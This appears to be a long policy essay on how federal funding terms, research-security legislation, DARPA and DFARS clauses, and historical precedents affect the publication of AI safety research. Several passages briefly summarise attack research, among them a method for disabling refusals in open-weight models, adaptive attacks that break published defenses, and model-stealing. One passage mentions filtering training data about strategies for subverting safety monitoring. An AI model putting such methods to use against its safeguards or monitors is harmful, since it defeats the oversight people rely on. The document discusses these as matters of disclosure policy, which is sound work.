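A sponsor that has no right to approve papers still decides whether to keep paying for the research. Executive Order 14332, which President Trump signed on 7 August 2025, strengthens this power over discretionary grants, whose recipients an agency chooses. Inside Government Contracts' *White House Issues Executive Order Focused on Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025) says agencies must check funding opportunities against their priorities and add terms that allow termination for convenience, which means an agency can end a grant even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. Political appointees must also review the grants, and the order bars money for, among other things, initiatives that "promote anti-American values".

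The government already has a similar right to end procurement contracts, so the order mainly affects teams with assistance awards. Lawyers writing in Mondaq argued that, by demanding new terms, the administration effectively conceded that most existing grants did not allow these terminations. A team with an older grant may therefore be better protected than one with a new grant, and has reason to read any amendment carefully before signing it.

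In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule to make the order's approach binding across the government. Mondaq's *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards, New Compliance Mandates* (2026) says agencies could end awards that no longer advanced their priorities or the national interest, and could suspend others for up to 90 days. Researchers could not appeal a discretionary termination within the agency and would have to go to court.

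The proposal would also restrict the use of grant money for publishing and conferences. According to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026), a grant could pay publication costs only if a statute expressly required them or the agency approved them in advance, case by case. It could pay for conference attendance only if the agency had approved it in the terms of the award. AI researchers can post preprints for free, so the first limit would probably do them little harm. The second could matter more because they publish much of their work at conferences. By withholding approval, an agency could make it harder for a team to present a paper, even if the agency claimed no right to review it.

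In defence of the rule, OMB argues that awards have not always matched the purposes Congress authorised or served the public, and that one binding set of rules would be simpler for recipients, according to Mondaq's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026). Nobody has a right to a grant, and ending one does not by itself forbid researchers to publish what they have already found. Senate Democrats objected that OMB was exceeding its statutory authority and undermining Congress's control of spending, according to The National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026).

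The rule is not in force. Congress barred OMB from finalising it, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December 2026, as The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains. That freeze appears to leave the executive order in effect. OMB had also received at least 164,000 comments, which it is supposed to review before it acts. A president could rewrite NSDD-189 without waiting for a freeze to end or for comments to be reviewed.

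Some agencies have not waited for OMB. In November more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that the National Science Foundation and the Education Department had proposed rules like OMB's, and that NASA and three other departments had tried to adopt parts of them. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) does not list the Defense Department among these agencies.

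Agencies have cancelled grants because of their content under two earlier orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and a district court blocked some of the terminations as viewpoint discrimination. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, leaving the injunction in place. The Legal 500 notes that a different appeals court had lifted another injunction against the same orders, so the law is unsettled. It is still conjecture that an agency would cut off an AI safety team for publishing an unwelcome result about a model's weaknesses. The team might also struggle to get the same protection, because it would have to persuade a judge that a finding such as an error rate expresses a viewpoint.

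Researchers may also give way to an agency's objections because they hope for another award. In 2008 COGR and AAU reported that many universities worried about clauses that let an agency object to a paper but not forbid publication. The universities might feel they had to comply to protect future funding. The fear is plausible, especially for a laboratory that depends on one program manager, but the associations did not document any university changing a paper for this reason.

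The evidence of self-censorship is even thinner. In its 2001 handout, COGR said that faculty whose work touched on satellites were declining to speak at conferences abroad and refusing visits from foreign colleagues, and that some worried about what they could teach. COGR gave no numbers or names, and it attributed the behaviour to export law, under which individuals risked prison, rather than to pressure from a sponsor. Self-censorship is hard to count because a researcher who drops a sensitive experiment leaves no rejected manuscript. The lack of good data is therefore no reason to dismiss the problem, but its size is unknown.

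### How much depends on negotiation

The surveys are better evidence of what happens when a university objects openly. Of the 91 publication clauses in the 2007 survey, the universities had settled 72 by the time it closed. They had negotiated different wording for 45, accepted 20 as proposed and refused the award in seven cases. The new wording was often a compromise. The AAU/COGR Task Force described universities that got the Pentagon's disclosure clause deleted. In most cases they accepted a 30-day period for review and comment instead, which lets the sponsor delay a preprint for that long but not stop it.

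The result depended heavily on the university. In 2007, universities accepted the disclosure clause unchanged in 11 cases, all at three institutions that had secure facilities and policies allowing such restrictions. Other universities turned down awards over the same clause. The task force said that support from an agency program officer could be critical, so a team has good reason to discuss publication with its sponsor before the lawyers start exchanging drafts.

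Negotiation also took time. Of the 74 cases in the first survey with usable dates, 55 lasted more than a month and three lasted more than six months. In one of the worst cases, a university had told its industrial partner at the proposal stage that it could not accept limits on publication or on foreign nationals, but the draft award included both. The parties took seven months to agree on publication terms, and the Pentagon then insisted that no foreign nationals work on the project. The university was likely to reject the subcontract, which was worth millions of dollars. A delay that long could leave an AI team studying outdated models.

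This record supports the claim that a researcher's protection depends on what her institution can negotiate, but it does not show that sponsors usually block publication. Neither survey tracked what happened to papers after the universities signed, and a contracting officer with the power to refuse papers may routinely approve them. The 20 universities did a significant amount of federal research, and some could afford to turn down an award. A small AI safety non-profit subcontracting to a defense company may have no contracts lawyer and no other source of money, so it would probably have more trouble getting the same clause removed.

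## The view that some AI safety results should be held back

Two groups want some AI safety results to stay private, at least for a while. Members of Congress and security officials argue that China turns open, defense-funded research into weapons. Some AI safety researchers worry that a published finding could help any company build more powerful models sooner, or help anyone break the models people already use.

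### The Select Committee's count of papers

For *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a joint report with the House education committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), set up in 2023, counted federally funded papers from 2014 to 2024 with co-authors in China. NTD's *China Exploits US-Funded Research to Boost Military, Report Says* reports totals of more than 8,800 papers funded by the Pentagon and 185 funded by intelligence agencies. More than 2,000 of the Pentagon-funded papers had co-authors with direct ties to China's defense sector. The select committee blamed a lack of legal guardrails, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *'Lack of Legal Guardrails'*, and said hundreds of millions of federal dollars had helped China advance in fields such as hypersonic weapons, semiconductors and AI.

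A second report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*, followed in September 2025 and covered papers published between June 2023 and June 2025. Investigators used a publication database to find about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. They then traced the co-authors' affiliations, mostly through Chinese-language sources, and tied more than 700 of the papers, just over half, to what they called China's defense research and industrial base. This broad category covers military bodies, state arms companies, laboratories designated for defense work, and every university that China's defense-science agency helps to run.

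The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gave a higher figure of about 800 defense-linked papers and put the funding behind all the projects at more than $2.5 billion. Its full title says this money funded the "Chinese military apparatus", but a co-authored paper does not show that any grant money went to the Chinese co-author.

One of the committee's examples is close to AI safety. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University wrote a 2025 paper with colleagues at two Chinese universities. One of the two, Beihang, has been on a Commerce Department restricted list since 2001. The paper was about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when outcomes are uncertain. The Navy funded it under a grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of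 Autonomous Systems". The committee saw uses in electronic warfare and cyber defense. It may be right, but the grant's title sounds far more military than the paper's subject, and economists and robotics engineers have used the same mathematics for decades.

A count of co-authored papers measures contact between researchers. Acknowledgments usually list every grant behind every author, so Pentagon money may have paid for only part of the work. The committee also treated all defense-funded projects as potentially dual-use, meaning they could have both civil and military applications. That assumption makes every co-authored paper look like a security problem, regardless of its content.

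The longer case studies are better evidence. The committee obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on defense-funded research. According to the documents, the partnership helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. The claim is specific and hard to dismiss, although a Chinese institution has some reason to exaggerate its achievements. In an older case, a doctoral student in an Air Force-funded laboratory at Duke University allegedly passed unpublished work on "invisibility cloak" materials to China, and Duke lost the chance to publish some of its own findings first.

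The committee criticised Pentagon officials who believe that fundamental research should stay open unless it is classified or controlled, writing that "such openness enables exploitation and targeting by China". Removing Chinese co-authors would do little to keep published results from China, however, since engineers in Beijing can download a paper whose authors are all American. In the Duke case, the alleged loss came before publication, through a student's access to the laboratory. Corson's panel worried about this kind of loss of know-how in 1982. The committee's best evidence therefore supports limits on who takes part in research more than limits on what researchers publish.

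### The SAFE Research Act

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed the Securing American Funding and Expertise from Adversarial Research Exploitation Act, or SAFE Research Act, alongside the 2025 report. The House passed it as an amendment to its defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) barred federal research agencies from funding any researcher who was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", or whose research collaborators were. The committee also wanted to deny Pentagon money to universities that partnered with such entities.

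The bill covered collaboration in the previous five years. According to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025), the bill counted research agreements, conference participation and study-abroad programmes as collaboration. AIP reported that researchers could avoid the penalty by ending a connection within 90 days of the bill's passage.

AAU and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) asked Congress to drop the measure. They told the armed services committees that its "enormously broad definitions" would in practice force universities to cut ties with many foreign institutions and researchers to keep federal funding. STM and AAP (2025), which represent scholarly publishers, feared the measure would damage the "transparent exchange of knowledge". More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the bill, according to the Asian American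 Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

AAU and APLU accepted some limits on collaboration and supported extending the fiscal 2025 act's narrower rule on listed institutions. A research office can check a list before it signs an agreement, but under the SAFE Research Act it would have had to investigate each collaborator's past and could have put a grant at risk by missing something.

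Congressional negotiators left the SAFE Research Act out of the final bill in December 2025. The House passed that bill 312 to 112, the Senate passed it 77 to 20, and the president signed it, according to Harvard's *Congress Wraps Up 2025* (2025). AAU noted that the law also requires the Defense Department to establish at least one AI institute at a university to work on a shared challenge or on the foundational science of AI for defense.

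The Pentagon adopted some of the committee's recommendations anyway. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, a departmental memorandum of 9 December barred assistance awards for fundamental research to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The audits that the department ordered at 30 universities in August 2026 led to more than 80 actions to end foreign relationships, according to its announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. The announcement mentions no withdrawn papers.

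Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. It would bar federal research funding for collaborations with foreign entities and individuals on existing government restricted lists. Relying on lists addresses part of the universities' complaint, but the law firm Choate warned in *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026) that the bill's definition of "research collaboration" covers routine activities.

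In October 2026 the committee published a rebuttal of its critics. The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* says the committee rejected arguments that stronger rules would harm academic freedom or that universities could police themselves. The committee also released more than 700 pages of investigative records from the National Science Foundation's inspector general, which describe undisclosed foreign jobs, pay and recruitment programmes. The records strengthen JASON's case for enforcing disclosure more than they strengthen any case for holding back papers.

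The House has passed its version of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved another by 18 votes to 9. AAU highlighted a section of the Senate bill that would write the Pentagon's research security programme into law. In mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and Democrats were due to take over both chambers in the next Congress. As things stand, a team with no foreign partners would be free to publish under either of Moolenaar's bills.

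### Information hazards

Safety researchers who favour withholding are concerned with a paper's content, whoever wrote it. Many use terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of his categories fit AI research well. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person could act on without being given the details. An attention hazard arises when publicity draws attention to something dangerous that was already public.

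A single preprint from our robustness team could create all of these hazards. Its attack code would be a data hazard, and the news that such an attack works would be an idea hazard. If the preprint became popular, it could also draw attackers to techniques that had gone unnoticed in older papers. Leaving out the code would address only the data hazard.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, adopted an unusually strict policy of keeping most new results inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, announced this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He feared that a clearer theory of how intelligent systems work would help other people build them before anyone knew how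 to make them safe. He also thought his researchers would censor their own thinking if they had to worry about whether each new idea was safe to share.

MIRI reported in December 2020 that this research had made limited progress and that it was considering changing strategy. Because the work is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading, or whether critics would have spotted the difficulties sooner if they had seen the research.

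Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a milder approach in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023). Researchers in this field try to reverse-engineer a model's computations. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that understanding a neural network better often suggests ways to improve it, so a safety paper can also advance capabilities. They recommended showing work with high potential for such misuse to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this concern some support when he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his company would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. But he was calling for more of this research, and a tool that helps a company explain a model's decisions does not necessarily make the model more powerful.

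A different argument concerns what future models will learn from safety papers. Developers train models on text that can include descriptions of the methods for monitoring those models. In *What Training Data Should Developers Filter to Reduce Risk from Misaligned AI?* (2025), Westover argued that developers should first remove information about safety measures and about strategies for subverting them. People could still read the papers under this approach, but a university team cannot make developers do the filtering.

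A more immediate problem is that a flaw in one company's system often affects others. Longpre and colleagues noted this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) and called for a coordinated way to report such flaws to every developer concerned. They also wanted outsiders to do more testing, with legal protection. Their proposal implies a period of private warning, but it would not justify permanent secrecy.

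### The case against untested defenses

The main reply to this view is that a defense is untested if outsiders can't attack it. Defenses in robustness research have often failed such tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on an effect that made them look harder to attack than they were. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

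The problem persisted with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. By adapting its attacks to each defense, the team got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time. If the inventors had kept their methods private, their users, possibly including the Pentagon, might still believe the original figures.

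This is a strong argument for publishing defenses. It is less persuasive for attacks, since carrying out an attack successfully already tests it. Publishing an attack helps mainly if readers can fix the flaw before others exploit it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often fix a flaw within days or weeks. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so delaying publication gives it less opportunity to protect existing users.

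### Cryptography, 1977 to 1982

Cryptographers had a similar argument in the late 1970s, when academics began to publish codes that the government might not be able to break. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had reason to fear that foreign governments would use the new methods. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms-export rules by presenting cryptography papers at an international conference. The agency said he had written on his own initiative.

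The letter worried universities. At Stanford, Martin Hellman took legal advice and presented his students' papers himself, since the university could defend a tenured professor more easily than a student. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the inventors of the RSA code had offered a technical report to readers of a popular magazine column, but delayed mailing copies while lawyers considered the risk. Both groups eventually published their work.

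In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his proposal, and the NSA offered to fund it instead. Adleman objected because he did not want an intelligence agency to influence his work through funding. The dispute is an early example of the concern that a researcher who accepts money from a security agency also accepts the agency's interest in secrecy.

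Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a law that would let the government review cryptography papers before publication. In 1981, a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system. The one member who dissented was George Davida, the Milwaukee researcher whose secrecy order the government had withdrawn within months. The voluntary system was the one Corson described, under which the NSA suggested very few changes.

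That record suggests most of the papers did not worry the NSA once its experts had read them. The review placed little burden on authors and did not stop the spread of public cryptography. RSA and related methods came to protect online shopping and banking. If the NSA had suppressed them in 1977, it would have denied Americans that protection.

A less public case from the same years shows that secrecy can work. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a code the government adopted for unclassified data, and by 1974 its engineers knew of a powerful method for attacking codes of that type. IBM's Don Coppersmith explained in a 1994 article that the company, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret to preserve an American advantage. It stayed secret for some 16 years, until academics published it in about 1990, because very few people knew it and none of them needed to publish.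 The designers had also strengthened the code against the attack, so its users were safer even though they did not know why.

An interpretability method that several universities are racing to develop is more like RSA, while the IBM case is a better model for a flaw that only a contractor and its military customer have the access needed to find.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic, but critics feared that their papers would help someone start one.

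The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, reviewed the manuscripts. In December 2011 it recommended that the authors publish their general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government passed the recommendation on as a request. The authors and the two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, were willing to consider leaving out the details if officials could find a way to give them to scientists who needed them for public health.

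Officials could not find a workable one, partly because NSDD-189 left classification as the means of compelling the authors. Classifying the manuscript would have been awkward because it came from the Netherlands, foreign reviewers had already read it, and Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta that September. Classification would also have kept the details from health officials abroad who were watching for the same mutations in wild birds.

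The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had implied. Both papers appeared by the end of June, although the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

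While the board was meeting, the government issued a policy for research of this kind. If an agency could not reduce a project's risks in other ways, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work in line with NSDD-189, or withhold funding. The policy let agencies raise concerns earlier, but they still had no option between a voluntary request and classification, the gap that had caused the trouble.

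The redaction request delayed the papers by some months, but all of the disputed science was still published. Supporters of the request can fairly answer that the government acted too late, when the experiments were over and the main result was known. An agency would have even less time to act on AI research, because a machine-learning team can post its preprint and code the day it finishes them, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had to wait for journals.

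### Sorting findings by risk

Both precedents suggest sorting results by what a reader could do with them and by whether anyone could use the same information to fix the problem, and neither supports restricting a whole field.

Explanatory methods carry the least risk. A paper on how a language model stores facts, for example, gives an attacker little to use directly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) is one exception. It explained why models refuse harmful requests, and the explanation also provided a way to disable refusals in models with public weights. A team that finds something similar should assess it as an attack, even if its grant was for explanatory research.

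General defenses are also good candidates for open publication, because they often fail when outsiders test them. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn how a system works, so its security should depend only on a secret key. AI teams can do the same by publishing a monitoring method while withholding a particular user's test questions or thresholds. If the method is worthless once people understand it, the sponsor needs to know that before relying on it.

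Deciding whether to publish attacks on public models is harder. For *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack, gave them time to respond, and published the method after OpenAI and Google had introduced defenses. They also withheld some of what they had learned about one of OpenAI's models. A short delay makes sense when a developer can fix the problem. The case for withholding code is stronger when the attack is cheap, works on many models and has no known remedy, but even then the delay needs an end date, since other researchers will probably find the same attack.

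The case for holding back results is strongest for weaknesses in fielded military systems. An error rate for the Army's vehicle classifier would be useful to an enemy and to hardly anyone else, and the few people who could fix the classifier already work for the Army or its suppliers. Outsiders without access to the system are also unlikely to discover the error rate. Even the Pentagon's most open policies allow restrictions on such results, and classification exists for these cases. DARPA's SABER programme, which pays teams to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems, is likely to produce results of this type.

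A paper can move up the scale without its authors knowing. Military suppliers often adapt models that anyone can download, and an attack on the original may still work on the adapted version. The robustness team would see only a public classifier and public photographs. Its sponsor might know that a drone uses the same classifier but be unable to tell the team without revealing classified information.

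## Who decides that a project is fundamental research, and what the sponsor may review

The sponsor has the final say on whether a project is fundamental research, and it may judge the project differently from the team doing the work if it knows about a military use. At DARPA, the process starts with the call for proposals, usually a broad agency announcement. Every such announcement includes DARPA's standing terms for grants and cooperative agreements, last updated in July 2025. In these terms, DARPA tells proposers that fundamental research may be enough to meet a programme's goals and that it "does not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind" to awards for such research.

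Proposers state whether they believe their work is fundamental research, but "the Government shall have sole discretion" to decide, and it also chooses the type of award. DARPA used the same wording in January 2024, so the rule predates the research-security measures of 2026.

The proposal is the team's best chance to influence the decision. DARPA asks proposers to explain their intended results clearly and justify calling any part of the work fundamental. An interpretability team could name the public models it will study and confirm that it needs no military data. It could also list conferences that publish comparable work, because NSDD-189 defines fundamental research by whether researchers ordinarily publish the results.

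DARPA may still fund a proposal that it decides is not fundamental research. It will either work with the proposer to change the statement of work, which describes the award's tasks, or require the proposer to accept restrictions. Suppose our robustness team proposes to attack a public image classifier and then the Army's vehicle classifier. DARPA could drop the second experiment and leave the rest unrestricted, or keep both and restrict the award. A team that values publishing over access to the Army's system should ask for the first option before DARPA drafts the award.

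If DARPA rejects a proposal over foreign ties, the proposer can challenge the decision, and DARPA then refers the dispute to the Pentagon's research office for mediation. The terms include no similar procedure for a team that disagrees with DARPA about whether its work is fundamental, though the team can negotiate or decline the money.

DARPA has placed some limits on its own discretion. According to the Department of Defense's page on DARPA's fundamental-research policy, DARPA will state in each science and technology solicitation and award announcement whether the activity is fundamental research, and fundamental-research awards will carry no publication restrictions. The policy has two exceptions. One is Carter's rare exception for work likely to disclose the performance of critical military systems. The other applies when control is "necessary for national security reasons", with no mention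 of classification. The agency would then have to classify the results under NSDD-189, so a university that receives a vaguer national-security restriction has good grounds to object.

The standing terms also help non-profit groups, which get no presumption of openness under Carter's memorandum when they do applied research off campus. DARPA expects work by a "university or non-profit research institution" to include fundamental research. A non-profit can cite this expectation, though it does not guarantee that the whole project will qualify.

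### The clause for research that is not fundamental

When DARPA decides that an award is not for fundamental research, it uses the wording on its *Public Release* page, with possible variations. The performer may not disseminate or publish information developed under the award "without prior written approval of DARPA's Public Release Center", and may share it only with its subawardees. DARPA also reviews technical reports before the performer first distributes them, to choose a distribution statement, the marking that shows who may receive a document.

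The clause lets DARPA veto publication, sets no deadline for a decision and does not limit the reasons for refusing. Because the restriction covers everything the project develops, even a paper about a harmless result needs approval.

In 2016 DARPA wrote a similar clause for procurement contracts and other transactions. The current version refers to "this award instrument", which could equally mean a cooperative agreement. A team with an assistance award therefore has to check for the clause before assuming it is free to publish.

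### The disclosure clause in procurement contracts

Contracts can contain another restriction. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's addition to the government-wide purchasing rules, includes clause 252.204-7000, "Disclosure of Information". Universities reported this clause more often than any other in the surveys of 2003–04 and 2007. It forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. The Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) reprints the clause with its three exceptions:

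- the contracting officer has approved the release in writing beforehand;
- the information was already in the public domain;
- the information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

The ban covers more than publication, because co-authors at other universities and conference reviewers are also outside the contractor's organisation. Read literally, the clause requires approval before a team submits its paper, even if the conference keeps submissions confidential. The public-domain exception lets the team discuss a published model or someone else's attack, but not its own new results.

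The fundamental-research exception applies only if the project involves no "covered defense information", which broadly means CUI connected with a defense contract. The agency must also have scoped and negotiated the project with both the contractor and the organisation doing the research. The contracting officer must then determine that the project is fundamental research, in accordance with NSDD-189 and the Young and Carter memoranda.

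The exception gives universities part of the contractual promise that COGR and AAU wanted. Once the officer has signed a determination, a university can cite a term of its contract as well as a presidential policy. Without a signature, the exception does not apply, even if the work clearly fits the definition.

A contractor that needs approval must request it at least 10 business days before the planned release and must identify the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause sets no deadline for the contracting officer's reply, and the team cannot post the paper until the officer approves it, even if the 10 days have passed.

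### What changed in the overhaul of 2025–2026

The government has been rewriting its purchasing rules, and some university guidance now cites the wrong section. The Pentagon is changing its rules in two phases, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). It first issues class deviations, which instruct contracting officers to use new text in place of the published regulation, the DFARS. It will then propose permanent rules for public comment. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* calls the deviations technically "temporary" exceptions to the DFARS.

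The instruction on when to use the disclosure clause moved from section 204.404-70(a), in the DFARS as revised in November 2025, to section 240.372-3(a), under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), issued in July. The clause kept its number and its date of October 2016, and the ban, the exceptions and the notice period are the same in both versions. DFARS's *Part 204*, as published in May 2026, still listed the old section, so lawyers could cite either section for the same clause and have a published source.

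The instruction directs contracting officers to use the clause when a contractor will see or generate unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". A contract solely to study public models should not meet that test, so the university can ask the officer to leave the clause out, and ask for a written determination if the officer refuses.

Under guidance issued with the July deviation, the determination can cover the whole contract or a specified portion of the statement of work, and the officer must record its scope in both the determination and the contract. The officer must make the determination when the project enters the statement of work, either before the award or in a modification that changes the tasks. An email from a program manager halfway through the project does not meet the recording or timing requirements.

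### Grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions

The instruction to use the disclosure clause covers solicitations and contracts, not assistance awards (grants and cooperative agreements). An assistance award can still restrict publication through its own terms, as universities found in 15 such awards in 2007. DARPA's assistance awards are mostly cooperative agreements, so its program manager may be involved in the work and see results long before the paper is ready. Seeing results early does not give the manager a right to stop the paper unless the agreement says so.

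DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes* (2016), a template other transaction for small businesses, had a separate article on the public release of information. The parties may also borrow the wording from contracts. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* shows a defense company's agreement, apparently an other transaction, that copies the disclosure clause almost word for word. An "Agreement Officer" replaces the contracting officer in approving releases and determining what is fundamental research. The August 2026 strategy's preference for other transactions may therefore not make publication easier.

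A team writing a proposal may not know which rules will apply. DARPA warns that a single funding opportunity can lead to contracts, grants, cooperative agreements or other transactions, and that the clauses in a contract depend partly on any publication restrictions. The team should state in the proposal which publication terms it can accept, whatever type of award DARPA chooses.

### Courtesy copies, comment periods and approval

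People use "prepublication review" for arrangements that have very different effects on a paper.

| Kind of review | What the sponsor may do | Effect on a preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy copy | Read the paper when the authors release it, or shortly before | Little or none |
| Comment period | Suggest changes within a fixed time, often 30 days | A delay, after which the authors decide |
| Approval before release | Refuse permission or make it conditional on changes | No release without permission |

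DARPA's clause for non-fundamental research and the DFARS disclosure clause both require the sponsor's approval before publication. The 30-day periods that universities negotiated in place of the disclosure clause only let the sponsor comment.

A clause's title doesn't reliably show whether it requires review or approval. A clause headed "review and comment" might forbid publication until the sponsor's concerns are "resolved", which amounts to an approval requirement if the sponsor decides when they are. An approval requirement can put the fundamental-research exemption at risk. A better clause would give the sponsor a fixed number of days to respond, treat silence as consent, and leave the final decision to the authors.

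A comment period can be useful because the sponsor may notice that a figure reveals another contractor's data, or that the researchers have misunderstood how the military uses a model. If the researchers keep the right to publish, they can take this advice without giving the sponsor control over their conclusions. But even 30 days is a long time in AI research, and a team could reasonably ask for 10.

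### DARPA's public-release process

A performer that needs approval sends its request to DARPA's Public Release Center. On its public-release page, DARPA asks performers to apply at least three weeks before the desired release date and to justify any request for a faster review. The performer attaches a submission form. In the email or cover letter, it gives the title and authors, a plain-language description of about 30 words, the length and type of document, any conference dates, and the program manager and award number.

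A team with a restricted DARPA contract should plan for three weeks rather than the 10 business days in the disclosure clause, though an answer isn't guaranteed within either period. DARPA warns that unusual file formats can take longer, and attack code or model weights might well count as unusual. The team should send these with the paper, because permission to release the paper may not cover the code.

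Many machine-learning conferences give authors only a week or two to answer reviewers' criticisms, often with new experiments. A team under an approval clause may not have time to get the new results approved. Before submitting the paper, the team could run the extra experiments reviewers are likely to ask for and include the results in its original approval request.

Fundamental research should be exempt from all of this. The page describes prepublication review as "not required" for unclassified fundamental research, whether a prime awardee or a subawardee does the work, and cites a Pentagon instruction on presenting papers at meetings. An older DARPA clearance instruction, archived in 2016, also exempted fundamental research from the public-release process.

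But further down the page, under a heading that mentions both fundamental and non-fundamental research, DARPA tells performers to submit a request for "all material intended for open publication". This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for papers, though it may concern only press releases and other publicity, which DARPA always reviews, even for fundamental-research awards. The specific exemption is probably the better guide, but an anxious administrator could follow the general instruction and hold up a paper for three weeks. A team can prevent this by asking for a sentence in the award that exempts its papers, talks, data and code.

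A university news office may want to announce a paper on the day the authors post it, but the announcement needs DARPA's approval even when the paper does not. DARPA also requires publicly released material to include a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The only exception is for peer-reviewed journal articles, so a preprint should include the disclaimer.

### Government employees and people with clearances

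An author may have to submit a paper for review even if the award doesn't require it. According to DARPA's page, all of the Defense Department's unclassified information must go through a security and policy review before public release. If a scientist at an Army laboratory helps our team write its paper, she will normally have to clear it through her laboratory, even though the university is free to publish. The team should therefore ask about the laboratory's review schedule before making her a co-author.

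Courts have strongly supported reviewing the writing of people who accept positions of trust. Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had agreed to submit his writing to the agency but published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still held that he had breached his duty to the agency and let the government take his profits.

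In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials challenged the review systems of the CIA, the Defense Department, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They argued that the rules were too vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. A federal appeals court in Virginia upheld the systems as reasonable, relying heavily on *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

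Both cases concerned people who had agreed to review as a condition of their work or their access to secrets, so they give an agency little help against a professor who has never had such work or access. But some professors hold clearances because they consult for the government. Anyone with a clearance promises not to disclose classified information. People who gain access to certain intelligence material also promise to submit related writing for review, and they remain bound by that promise after they leave. A professor who has seen classified reports on attacks against military AI may therefore have to submit a robustness paper for review, even if her uncleared students could have posted the same paper immediately. She should ask the agency that granted her access what she must submit, and settle the matter before she joins the project.

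### A university working under a company's contract

Suppose a company wins a DARPA procurement contract to build a prototype that helps drone operators identify vehicles. It hires a university to find out which internal features of image models drive their decisions, using only public models and public photographs. The university's study could be fundamental research even though the prototype is not.

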